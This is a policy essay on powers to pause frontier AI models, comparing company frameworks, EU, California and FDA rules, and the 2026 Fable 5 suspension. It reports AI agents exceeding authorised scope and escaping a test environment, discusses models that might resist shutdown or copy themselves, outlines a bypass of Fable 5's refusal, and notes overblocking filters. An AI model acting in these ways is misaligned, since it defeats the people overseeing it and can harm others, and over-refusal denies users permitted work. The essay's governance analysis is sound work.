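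In August 2026, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, and in September it paused most work in which its most capable models use tools. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. These halts must have been expensive, and they suggest that OpenAI's managers take some dangers seriously. But we can learn little from them about the committee, whose power matters most when the managers want to carry on.

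Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has no comparable power over a particular model. It chooses directors, who can replace the chief executive. The trust could therefore in principle end a dangerous project by changing who runs the company, but that would take far too long in an emergency.

From 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for managing catastrophic risks, committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. Under the version in force since February 2026, that commitment no longer applies when Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that a company that stops alone could lose years of work without making the world safer. But the new condition means the commitment lapses when the race is closest, which is probably when a pause would matter most. An order that bound every developer at once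 would avoid the problem of one company stopping alone.

Other companies promise even less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria in 2025. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic's was the highest at 34%. Most of the policies used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and left it unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any of these companies breaking its commitments.

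A company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%, so companies could improve a lot just by copying rivals. The law gives them little reason to do so. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own policy, but a promise only to consider a pause is hard to violate.

### Governments that can order a halt

The European Commission has the broadest power of any Western authority over advanced models. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model (one that can perform many different tasks) and demand access to it, including the source code. Under Article 93, it can ask the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these requests with fines of up to 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever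 is higher.

Article 93 also lets the Commission ask for measures to reduce a risk, but only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a risk across the EU. Oddly, the article doesn't repeat this test for a recall, which is more drastic but only has to meet the vaguer standard of being "necessary and appropriate". Article 93 sets no maximum length for a restriction. Because it concerns models on the EU market, it probably wouldn't have covered the unreleased model in OpenAI's tests.

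In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, citing a data leak and the lack of an age check or a legal basis for collecting so much personal information. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks, and the authority let it return after the company added an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. The authority had used a privacy law that did not mention chatbots. It could act quickly partly because it only had to show a problem with data, which is much easier than showing that a model is dangerous.

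China's interim measures on generative AI allow regulators to suspend a service if the provider refuses to correct a violation or the violation is serious. But violations include generating content the government forbids, so the power to suspend a service also helps the government control what chatbots say.

Few other governments could do anything similar on safety grounds. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the rules in places that have some influence in AI but no company building the most advanced models. Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and almost none of the bodies that evaluate AI had the power to act on their findings. None of the twenty jurisdictions except the EU required a model's developer to undergo an evaluation.

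Schwab and colleagues also found that prohibitions address how people use AI nearly four times as often as what a system can do. Enforcement then has to wait until someone has done harm. These governments can't easily stop a training run in California anyway, but Italy's example shows that a country can halt a product's use at home without any say over its development.

In the United States, no federal agency has a general power to halt an AI model because it is dangerous. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asks Congress to go beyond current law and create a power to block dangerous models. Officials can try using laws written for other purposes, such as export controls, or go to court. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 over its agents' attacks, but a lawsuit is a slow way to stop a running program.

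*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully and quickly cut off an AI system's electricity if the system escaped its operator's control. They would first have to find the computers running it. Data centres also have backup power, which kept them running in two recent events when they lost their connection to the grid. Colgan and colleagues add that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out that decision.

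Three proposals for emergency shutdowns were under consideration in California and Congress on 23 November 2026, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, and none had become law. A proposed ballot initiative in California would also allow some intervention, by creating a commission that could issue emergency orders and, in limited circumstances, delay an expansion of a model's capabilities, according to the state's Legislative Analyst's Office.

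### The parts of a pause

Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complains that lawmakers want AI kill switches without making clear who would use them, what they would shut off, or when. A law that creates a power to pause must specify at least what triggers a pause, how much evidence the overseer needs, exactly what stops and for how long, who can extend the pause, who hears an appeal, and what ends the pause.

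American drug regulators answered most of these questions long ago. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can order a clinical hold, which delays or suspends a trial of an experimental drug. It does so routinely, for roughly one in ten new applications.

Under the regulations, the FDA can impose a hold if a trial exposes people to an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury, if the doctors running it aren't qualified, or if the company hasn't supplied enough information to judge the risk. The last ground is particularly useful because it avoids the Catch-22 of Davis-Besse. The FDA doesn't have to prove that a drug is dangerous when the company hasn't provided the evidence needed to tell.

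A hold on a drug trial can be complete or partial. Under a partial hold, for instance, patients already taking the drug may continue, but the trial can't enroll new ones. An AI overseer could similarly close a model to new customers while letting hospitals that already depend on it keep their access. This would still be a pause, because it limits only who uses the model.

Before imposing a hold, the FDA normally tries to resolve the problem with the company, unless patients are in immediate and serious danger. It can give the order by telephone but must explain it in writing within 30 days. The company can ask for reconsideration and take the dispute to more senior officials.

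A clinical hold has no set end date. The company decides how to fix the problem and sends a full response, and the FDA has 30 days to answer. The hold stays in force even if the FDA misses that deadline. The same agency starts the hold, decides how long it lasts, and hears the first appeals. The FDA must give its reasons, which is a safeguard, but a company whose drug is its only product may run out of money before it wins the argument.

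How long a hold lasts can depend a good deal on the regulator. In September 2020, AstraZeneca paused its COVID-19 vaccine trials worldwide after a volunteer in Britain developed a neurological illness. British and American regulators were considering much the same case, but the British let their trial resume within a week, while the FDA kept the American one on hold until late October. The FDA may have been right to be careful, but an AI company with two overseers should expect similar disagreements.

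Stock exchanges leave much less to judgement. In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 stops all trading for 15 minutes, except late in the trading day. Everybody knows the trigger and the length of the pause in advance, and nobody needs to appeal. This works because the index is a single number that everyone can see. An AI overseer could use the same method for a few measurable events, such as an agent reaching the internet from a sealed test, but no single number can show whether a system is dangerous.

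### How much evidence is enough

An overseer that keeps checking a safe system will eventually see something alarming by chance. If it runs an independent test every week, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%.

Medical researchers have the same problem when they look at a trial's results before it has finished. They divide the difference between the patients who got the drug and those who didn't by its typical chance variation, and call the result z. If they look only once, at the end, they usually call the result significant if z is above 1.96 or below -1.96, which happens by chance 5% of the time when the drug does nothing. If they looked five times and stopped whenever z passed either threshold, they would get a false positive about 14% of the time.

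A common solution is the O'Brien-Fleming boundary, which sets a different bar for each look. With five equally spaced looks and an overall false-alarm rate of 5%, the bars are:

| Look | Share of the data | z needed to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 |

The formula behind these figures is z = 2.04 × √(5/k), where k is the number of the look.

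The threshold for stopping is higher early on because results from small samples vary more. This amounts to requiring about the same gap in total deaths between the two groups at every look. In a trial with 1,000 patients, of whom about a fifth die, researchers would need a gap of about 26 deaths to stop it at the end, such as 113 against 87. They would need the same gap at the first look, when there are only 200 patients, so the deaths might have to split 33 to 7. Only a very large effect or a very unlikely fluke could produce that split.

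Requiring strong evidence to stop early makes sense when stopping is final. Researchers who end a 1,000-patient trial after 200 patients lose the data that would have shown whether the early result was a fluke. They often require less evidence to stop because a drug seems harmful than because it seems to work, since waiting could harm the patients.

An overseer can use a short pause in the use of an AI system to collect more evidence, and then lift the pause. Suppose a pause costs $10 million a day and would prevent $1 billion of damage if the danger is real. A one-day pause is worth imposing if the chance of real danger is above 1%. A 30-day pause costs $300 million, so the chance would have to be above 30%. The overseer should therefore be able to stop a system briefly on weak evidence, but should need better evidence each time it asks to extend the pause. Nobody will know these probabilities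 precisely, and an overseer that wants a pause will be tempted to overestimate them.

AI overseers should set the tests, dates and passing thresholds in advance, as researchers do in drug trials. Otherwise, an overseer that dislikes a company, or the company itself, can keep testing until it gets the result it wants.

### Three proposals compared

Three proposals each answer some of the seven questions: Anthropic's June 2026 framework for governments, the recommendations California's governor published in November, and the contractual stop that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose. The California terms below come mainly from UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

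| | Anthropic's options | California's recommendations | Rosenbacke and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | One of four listed violations | An imminent catastrophic threat, or a serious risk of losing human control | A listed action, or a next step taken before the promised checks are complete |
| Evidence | Company reports and independent evaluations | "Compelling evidence" | Left to the contract |
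| Scope | Further releases, and in extreme cases models already in use | The least restrictive measure that removes the threat | The listed action |
| Length and extension | Until the company corrects the violation; emergency orders lapse unless a court upholds them | While the imminent danger lasts | A short emergency stop that only an independent body can extend |
| Appeal | The agency has to sue, or the company gets a fast court review | The company can go to court, but the order applies meanwhile | A fast right of appeal |
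| End | Correction of the violation | The danger has passed | Completion of checks fixed in advance, for a halt under the checking rule |

Anthropic offers its proposed provisions as options for lawmakers to choose from. They set out four violations: the developer hasn't completed or published the required reports and evaluations, the evaluator was unqualified or had a stake in the result, the evaluator didn't have enough time or access, or the company's own risk assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The rules would cover only large companies whose models took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train.

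Under the option that Anthropic calls "cabined discretion", the government agency could not act on its own view of the risk. This strongly protects a company from officials who want to punish it for its politics. But if the company and a lenient evaluator both miss a danger that the agency's own scientists can see, none of the four violations has clearly occurred. The agency could perhaps argue that the evaluator was unqualified, but that would be a roundabout way to stop a dangerous model. A better rule might let the agency order a second evaluation, by an evaluator it picks at random, and act on the result.

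Anthropic is also proposing rules for itself and its competitors. That doesn't make the rules bad, and the company deserves some credit for asking for a power to block its own products. But the remedies it lists concern deployment, and none expressly halts a training run.

California's recommendations do cover training. The press release *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) proposes giving the state the power to order an immediate shutdown and to cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI. According to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, the state would step in only if the company failed or refused to contain a grave danger, and a full shutdown would be a last resort.

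The order would stay in force during a court challenge unless a judge suspended it. This is sensible in an emergency, because a company could otherwise keep a dangerous system running just by filing a challenge. Under Anthropic's main option for court enforcement, by contrast, the agency normally gets no court order until it wins its case. Anthropic makes an exception for imminent catastrophes, so the two proposals are closer in an emergency.

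The California trigger is hard to meet. State law already defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of theft or damage in a single event, Jefferson Public Radio reports. The Hugging Face break-in fell far short of this, although 700 agents attacking another company might count as a serious risk of losing human control. The state would also have to find out in time. The recommendations would cut the deadline for reporting serious incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, or 24 hours for an imminent catastrophe. But a company can report an incident only after noticing it, and OpenAI was slow to notice the July intrusion.

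California's recommendations address the practical side of shutdowns better than most proposals do. Developers would prepare shutdown procedures with their cloud providers, covering training, agents and access to the model. Outside experts would test these procedures regularly, partly to check that a model couldn't resist being switched off or copy itself elsewhere. After every shutdown order, the state's emergency office would investigate and update its guidance. The recommendations acknowledge that a model already running on other people's computers is hard to disable. They need the legislature's approval, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra says he will move quickly to put "real shutdown authority into law".

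Rosenbacke and colleagues start with a contract because it doesn't have to wait for a legislature. The power to stop the system would belong to someone who doesn't report to the company's chief executive. Every override would require a named person and a published reason. The supervisor would also have to record its decisions not to act, which is a good idea because a supervisor that never stops anything would otherwise leave no evidence of its mistakes.

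Rosenbacke and colleagues also want each company to publish how long each new generation of its models took to build and how long an independent team needed to complete a review defined in advance. The company would promise not to take the next major step until it had completed certain checks, resolved or openly accepted specified uncertainties, and reviewed serious incidents. A pause would then depend on whether the company had done this work, which is much easier to judge than whether a disaster is coming. Somebody would still have to decide what counts as a completed check, and Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that rules like this shift discretion without removing it.

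The short list of things a supervisor may halt would not have helped much in July 2026, because nobody at OpenAI decided to let the agents out of the test environment. The contract should also allow a supervisor to stop activities that have already gone wrong. With that power, a supervisor inside the company might have seen the June alarm and halted the tests.

A more basic weakness of a contract is that a company can withdraw, reorganise or move the work abroad if a stop would make it lose years of work. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers refuse to deal with companies that leave, and that binding stops begin only after a set number of developers have signed. They accept that this will hold only willing companies and that a law will be needed for the rest.

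None of the three proposals gives much detail on how many days a pause can last. This matters because a "short" pause could mean an hour to an engineer and a month to a lawyer. A reasonable rule would let the overseer pause a system for up to, say, 72 hours on its own authority, and require a court or an independent panel to approve anything longer.

### When the evaluator runs out of time

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a June 2026 blueprint for a federal law, would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block the release. If CAISI missed the law's deadline for the evaluation because it lacked staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty.

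*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary that shares the blueprint's title, calls this a rule "whose failure mode is automatic permission". The requirement would restrain companies least when CAISI was busiest. If CAISI could run two evaluations at once, each taking four weeks, and five companies submitted models in the same week, it would finish two evaluations after four weeks, two more after eight and the last after twelve. With a six-week deadline, three of the five companies could release their models before CAISI had finished evaluating them. A company with something to hide might choose to submit its model in a busy week.

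OpenAI has a good reason for the deadline, since without one officials could block a model by doing nothing. Khan grants that the blueprint avoids putting a single government censor between a company and its users. She suggests a time-limited extension when CAISI is late, and funding that keeps pace with the number of evaluations. In the example, one four-week extension would let CAISI finish four of the five evaluations.

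Anthropic's framework, published about a week after OpenAI's blueprint, handles the same situation in nearly the opposite way. It would count as a violation if an independent evaluator lacked enough time or access, and the agency could seek to keep the company's further models off the market until the company fixed the problem. This removes the developer's incentive to rush the evaluator, but a slow evaluator could then delay a release through no fault of the developer.

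Drug regulation has a deadline much like OpenAI's. A company may start its first trial of a new drug 30 days after the FDA receives the application, even if the agency hasn't finished its review, unless the FDA imposes a hold. But the FDA can still halt the trial at any time after it starts. CAISI would have no such power under OpenAI's blueprint. The comparison suggests that an automatic release is tolerable only if the evaluator can finish its work afterwards and somebody can act on the findings.

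If a developer plans to publish a model's weights and the evaluator misses its deadline, the release should wait longer, because nobody can recall weights once they are published. This extra wait should have a fixed limit so that officials can't delay the release forever. The clock should start only when the evaluator has working access to the model. Otherwise a company could use up the evaluator's time by handing over the model late.

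## How a power to pause becomes a power to direct

An overseer can strongly influence what companies release without ever pausing anything, because companies will change their products to avoid a pause. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal explained how this happens in a 1978 paper on public budgets. In their model, an official proposes a budget that voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, spending goes to a level fixed in advance. The worse that level is for the voters, the more the official can get them to accept.

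The same reasoning applies to an AI release. Suppose we score models for restrictiveness, from 0 for one that answers anything to 10 for one that answers nothing. The developer wants to release its model at 2, and the overseer wants 8. A withheld model counts as 10, since nobody can use it. Each side prefers whichever outcome is closer to the score it wants.

The overseer can stop the release but can't change the model. If it stops the release, the outcome is 10, two points from the 8 it wants, so it will accept anything from 6 to 10. The developer therefore offers 6. The overseer approves the model without ordering any changes, but the model is four points more restrictive than the developer wanted. Counting pauses would miss this influence.

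In general, if the overseer prefers a score of v and regards withholding the model as equivalent to a score of w (with w at least as large as v), the developer offers 2v − w or its own preferred score, whichever is higher. The overseer's influence therefore depends on how bad a pause would be for it. If hospitals relied on the model, withholding it might be as bad for the overseer as a score of 14, and the developer could release the model at a score of 2. The table shows how the outcome changes with the overseer's powers or costs.

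| The overseer's position | Why the bargain ends where it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It can stop any release, but minds doing so (withheld counts as 10) | It accepts anything from 6 to 10 | 6 |
| It can stop any release at no cost to itself (withheld counts as 8) | It accepts only 8 | 8 |
| It can commit to naming the terms of release | The developer prefers 8 to no release | 8 |
| It can stop only releases below a legal floor of 4, and a court enforces this | The developer can safely release at 4 | 4 |

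An overseer that loses nothing from a pause gets 8 whether or not it is allowed to set the terms. So a law that forbids rewriting but lets the overseer pause for any reason may achieve very little.

These results rest on strong assumptions. They assume that restrictiveness is a single number, that each side knows what the other wants, and that they bargain only once. They also assume that the overseer accepts an offer when it is indifferent, that the developer would rather release a very restrictive model than none, and that the court measures restrictiveness correctly and immediately. In practice, an overseer that expects to see the same company again in six months might reject a 6 now to get a 7 next time. The bargaining model also doesn't show which side is right about how restrictive the AI should be. If anything below 8 is dangerous, the legal floor of 4 produces the worst result in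 the table.

### The suspension of Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one AI model. It gave Mythos 5, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to a few trusted partners for defensive work, and released Fable 5, which has strong safeguards against hacking, to the public. Three days later, a US government order led Anthropic to take both offline.

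Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon notified Anthropic, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also raised the flaw on 11 June during a call with White House officials on another matter. The officials encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The next day, the administration told Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the models. A source familiar with the company said Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

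At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, describes running a script that repeatedly sent Fable 5 the word "hi" and stopped getting answers at 9:59 pm.

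Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) also says specific details were lacking. Lutnick probably named a general danger without explaining what had made it urgent. The licence requirement applied "until further notice".

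Officials gave further reasons outside the letter. David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, wrote that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. He said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix it or withdraw the model, and that the administration therefore acted reluctantly (Nolan, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026). A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had at first said this was "not a real issue" (*They screwed us*, 2026). A source close to the company denied that it had refused to resolve the problem.

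Officials were also angry about who had access to Mythos. They had approved a list of 111 organisations and then learned that about 50 more had received it, including a South Korean telecoms company they suspected of ties to China. Anthropic quickly cut off the telecoms company, and a person close to Anthropic denied that it had withheld the company's name. According to The Spokesman-Review's *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust*, defence and intelligence officials had wanted export controls even before Amazon's warning. One person cited in Albergotti (2026), *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, said the controls were partly a response to suspicions that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos.

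One official accused Anthropic of not complying with a voluntary testing scheme. President Trump had signed the order creating the scheme only on 2 June, and officials had 60 days to work out part of the process. Anthropic says the government had explicitly approved Fable 5's release.

The government had legitimate reasons to worry about who could use Mythos, but Fable 5's users had nothing to do with the list of partners. Anthropic also could not easily tell what would satisfy everyone, and engineers cannot test a model against the goal that the source familiar with the administration's thinking described to Axios. If perfect safeguards were impossible, the source said, the answer might be a change of attitude so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy."

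### How serious was the flaw?

Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's report, thought the reported flaw should never have led to export controls. She said the researchers took code with known flaws, added some of their own, and asked Fable 5 to review it for security issues. Fable 5 refused. They then asked it to "fix this code", which it did, and they took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts for testing the repairs. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, thezvi quotes her account and concludes that there was no jailbreak. He still thinks the White House needs the power to have such a model taken offline for a good reason, and that it should get some deference in an emergency.

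Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company later tested other models and that several weaker ones found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do that too. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but more than 100 security experts and executives made a similar argument in an open letter, according to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*. Officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities, but Anthropic said on 12 June that they had given it only verbal evidence.

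### What Anthropic did to get its models back

The administration wanted Anthropic to account for everyone who had received Mythos and to strengthen Fable 5's protections. Anthropic worked with the government to train a new safety filter, called a classifier, that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. An older model, Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests.

The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic admits this but gives no figure, so outsiders can't weigh this drawback against the benefit. If the classifier wrongly blocked one extra request in a hundred, a programmer who made 50 requests a day would have one more blocked every other day. Users soon complained that the filters blocked many programming tasks, according to it-daily's *Disappointment Follows the Relaunch of Claude Fable 5*. But Fable 5's filters were unusually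 strict even before the order, so the government isn't responsible for every one of these refusals.

Anthropic committed to giving the government expanded early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It promised to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and misuse, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry-wide standard. When Lutnick lifted the controls, he wrote that Anthropic had also agreed to work with the government on "releases for Mythos, Fable and future models", according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*.

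On 26 June, the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. No US law requires anyone to approve an AI model before release.

### Which power did the government use?

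Formally, the order changed only who could access the models and did not cover their answers. In effect, it was a pause with no time limit. Officials set a condition for lifting it and also used a power to inspect, since CAISI's researchers examined the safeguards before and after the change.

It's less clear whether the government also rewrote Fable 5. An overseer without the power to rewrite a model must not change its filters either, but Anthropic built the new classifier, and no public evidence shows that officials dictated its design. But according to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials insisted on safeguards nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts think no one knows how to build. When a company can't meet a condition, it has to keep offering more until officials decide it has done enough.

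The episode fits the bargaining model fairly well. Anthropic believed that the bypass exposed only routine defensive work, yet it made Fable 5 more restrictive to satisfy officials who could keep the model offline indefinitely. Anthropic was losing sales to the suspension while preparing to list its shares, and the officials who ordered it had much less to lose.

Anthropic may not have conceded much, however. Companies often block a bypass once someone reports it, and Anthropic had already worked with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years. The commitment about future releases is more troubling than the classifier, because officials obtained it by suspending two models and it covers models that don't exist yet.

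No court decided whether the order was lawful. Export control experts told Reuters that people use AI models remotely, and the export rules don't control remote use. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was "on very shaky legal ground". Even so, a company whose main product is offline has little use for a court victory a year later. In the bargaining model, the legal floor holds the result at 4 only because a court enforces it at once.

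### Ethics boards that edit

Research ethics boards in the United States moved much more gradually from stopping studies to directing them. Federal rules let a board approve a study, reject it or require modifications, and nobody else at the institution can approve a study that the board hasn't approved. The board must give its reasons when it rejects a study, but the rules don't expressly require reasons when it demands changes.

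Lee Green and three colleagues described what this can lead to in *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (2006). They needed approval for one low-risk study at 43 clinics for military veterans. One site exempted the study from review, ten gave it a quick review, 31 required a full one, and one rejected it as too risky. About three quarters of the sites sent the paperwork back between one and six times. Only 12% asked for changes to procedure or substance. Most resubmissions concerned the wording of the consent form.

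Some of the edits made the study worse. Twelve sites asked for changes that would have increased the risk to participants, and two insisted on them. The approvals took about 4,680 hours of staff time. A board loses almost nothing when a study waits another month, but the researchers' grant is running out, so researchers usually accept edits they think are pointless.

This was a single study, and it doesn't show that boards edit more than they used to. The historian Zachary Schrag's *Ethical Imperialism* (2010) shows how rules written mainly with medical experiments in mind spread to interviews by sociologists and historians. A 2017 revision of the federal rules excluded oral history.

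The power to require modifications is useful because a board that could only approve or reject studies would have to reject a good one over a single misleading sentence, or approve it with the sentence left in. But the board could instead say that patients would misunderstand the risk of bleeding, and let the researchers write a clearer sentence. An AI overseer could likewise point out a problem with a company's safety tests or warnings and let the company fix it.

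### Pressure without an order

Officials can also direct a company without using any formal power. In 1956, Rhode Island created a commission to warn the public about books it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission couldn't ban anything, but it sent distributors lists of objectionable titles, thanked them in advance for their cooperation, and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. A police officer then visited to ask what they had done. One distributor, which received at least 35 of these notices, stopped selling the listed books, including ones that adults could lawfully buy.

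In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the US Supreme Court held that this was unconstitutional censorship. The justices looked at what the commission did, not just at its legal powers, and observed that people don't lightly disregard "thinly veiled threats" from officials.

In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), a gun-rights group claimed that Maria Vullo, the head of New York's financial regulator, had offered to go easy on unrelated violations if the insurance market Lloyd's stopped doing business with gun groups. The group said she made the offer when she met Lloyd's executives after a school shooting in 2018. She also sent letters urging insurers and banks to consider the "reputational risks" of such business.

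The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that, if this was true, Vullo had violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to shun it, but may not use their power over a company to punish speech they dislike. But in 2025, an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from the NRA's claim because the law had not been clear enough in 2018.

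Pressure is also hard to prove. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), people who blamed the government for the removal of their social media posts lost because they couldn't show a close enough link between what officials had said and what the platforms did. A chatbot user would usually have even less evidence of such a link.

In the Fable 5 case, senior officials first sought a voluntary takedown, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*. If Anthropic had agreed, there would have been no order to challenge, and the public might never have learned the reason for the takedown. OpenAI then delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited access to a small group of vetted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he didn't mind extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers." Such a request may be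 sensible, and companies should be able to agree to one, but after 12 June OpenAI knew what could happen to a company that refused.

A law could require an overseer to publish every request it makes about a release, perhaps after a delay if the details would help attackers. A determined official could still make a request by phone, but the company would have a reason to ask for it in writing, and an unpublished request would look improper.

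### Limiting the grounds for a pause

A closed list of grounds, fixed by law in advance, works like the legal floor in the bargaining model only if the grounds are reasonably precise. Suppose the developer thinks the floor is equally likely to be at 4 or 6, and that a release below the floor would end with the model withheld for good. If the developer releases at 4, it loses 2 points if the model gets through and 8 if it doesn't, an average of 5. If it releases at 6, it loses 4 for certain. So it releases at 6, the same result an overseer with no legal limits would get in the first row of the table.

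For a case like Fable 5, one ground for a pause might be that a bypass gives users a dangerous capability they couldn't get from models already on the market. Lutnick's department could have tested this in a few days, and if Anthropic's results are right, the bypass gave users no such capability. Anthropic is drafting a similar scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They would score a jailbreak on how much capability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. The criteria look sensible, but the companies that write the scale shouldn't also decide which score justifies suspending their products.

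Written reasons make it harder for officials to change the grounds for an order later. If Lutnick had written that the problem was Amazon's bypass, it would have been harder for officials to add the list of Mythos partners to the terms for lifting the order. If some evidence has to stay secret for national security, a judge could read it privately.

An expiry date limits what an overseer can gain by misusing a pause. Suppose the floor is at 4 and an overseer pauses a lawful release anyway. If waiting for the pause to lapse is as bad for the developer as conceding one point on the scale, the developer will concede at most one point, to 5. But if the overseer can keep renewing the pause on its own authority, the developer is again bargaining with someone who can wait indefinitely. An independent body should therefore decide on any extension.

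If the overseer were barred from prescribing a fix, the company would choose its own, but the overseer would still have to set a standard that some model can meet. No model can meet "Nobody can bypass it", but a company could meet a demanding standard such as "Outside testers with two weeks and full access cannot use it to break into a bank's network."

### The case for discretion

Wills, writing for the research organisation GovAI, would give supervisors a good deal of discretion, because nobody can foresee every danger from a technology that changes so fast. A closed list written in 2026 will probably miss something that matters in 2028. The supervisor would then be unable to stop a dangerous release while the legislature debated an amendment.

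The Fable 5 suspension is weaker evidence against this view than it first appears. Wills wants the people with discretion to know the companies deeply by reading internal documents, observing meetings and interviewing staff. In June, the people with the knowledge did not make the decision. CAISI had tested the safeguards and, Anthropic says, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, but senior officials decided to act after a phone call about a report that few people had read. Experienced supervisors might have checked the report, found little in it and asked for a small fix.

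But a supervisor's power to relax oversight creates some of the benefits Wills describes as well as the dangers. He argues that companies will cooperate because they know that being forthcoming can lead to lighter oversight. The NRA accused Vullo of similarly offering Lloyd's lighter enforcement if it dropped a client she disliked. An AI supervisor who can reward companies for being open about safety tests could use the same power to reward a company for softening its chatbot's answers about the government.

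Wills takes his model from bank supervision, which has a mixed record. Supervisors long examined banks for reputational risk, the phrase Vullo used in her letters. Banks complained that examiners used it to push them into dropping lawful but unpopular customers, and in 2025 the Federal Reserve told its examiners to stop considering it. Discretion also doesn't ensure that supervisors act when they should. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings against it when it collapsed in 2023, and the Federal Reserve, in its own review, blamed its supervisors for not pressing hard enough.

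Wills concedes that discretion can lead to arbitrary or biased decisions and leave companies unsure how to comply. He thinks careful design and good hiring can keep these problems in check. Good hiring matters a lot, but a law also has to work under officials its drafters wouldn't have hired.

Supervisors need discretion most when deciding where to look. An inspector who can follow a suspicion will find dangers that no list mentions, and a company loses relatively little if the suspicion is wrong. The grounds for stopping a system should be listed and much narrower, except that the overseer could impose a single pause of a few days for a danger nobody foresaw. To keep the system offline longer, it would have to persuade a court, using evidence the company could answer. Under this rule, Lutnick's department would have had to explain to a judge within days in June what Fable 5 let people do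 that older models did not.

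## Keeping the overseer independent and answerable

The order that took Fable 5 offline came from a cabinet secretary whom the president can dismiss at any time. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had much better protection from the White House in 2001, but it still let the Davis-Besse nuclear plant keep running, partly on evidence from the company that wanted to delay a shutdown. An AI overseer could fail in either way, so it needs to be independent of both the companies it oversees and the government of the day.

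Whether companies or governments pose the greater threat to an overseer's independence depends on its powers. Companies are the main threat to an overseer that can only inspect, because they hold the evidence and dislike bad publicity. If the overseer can also pause a system, a government could use it to punish a company whose chatbot criticises ministers.

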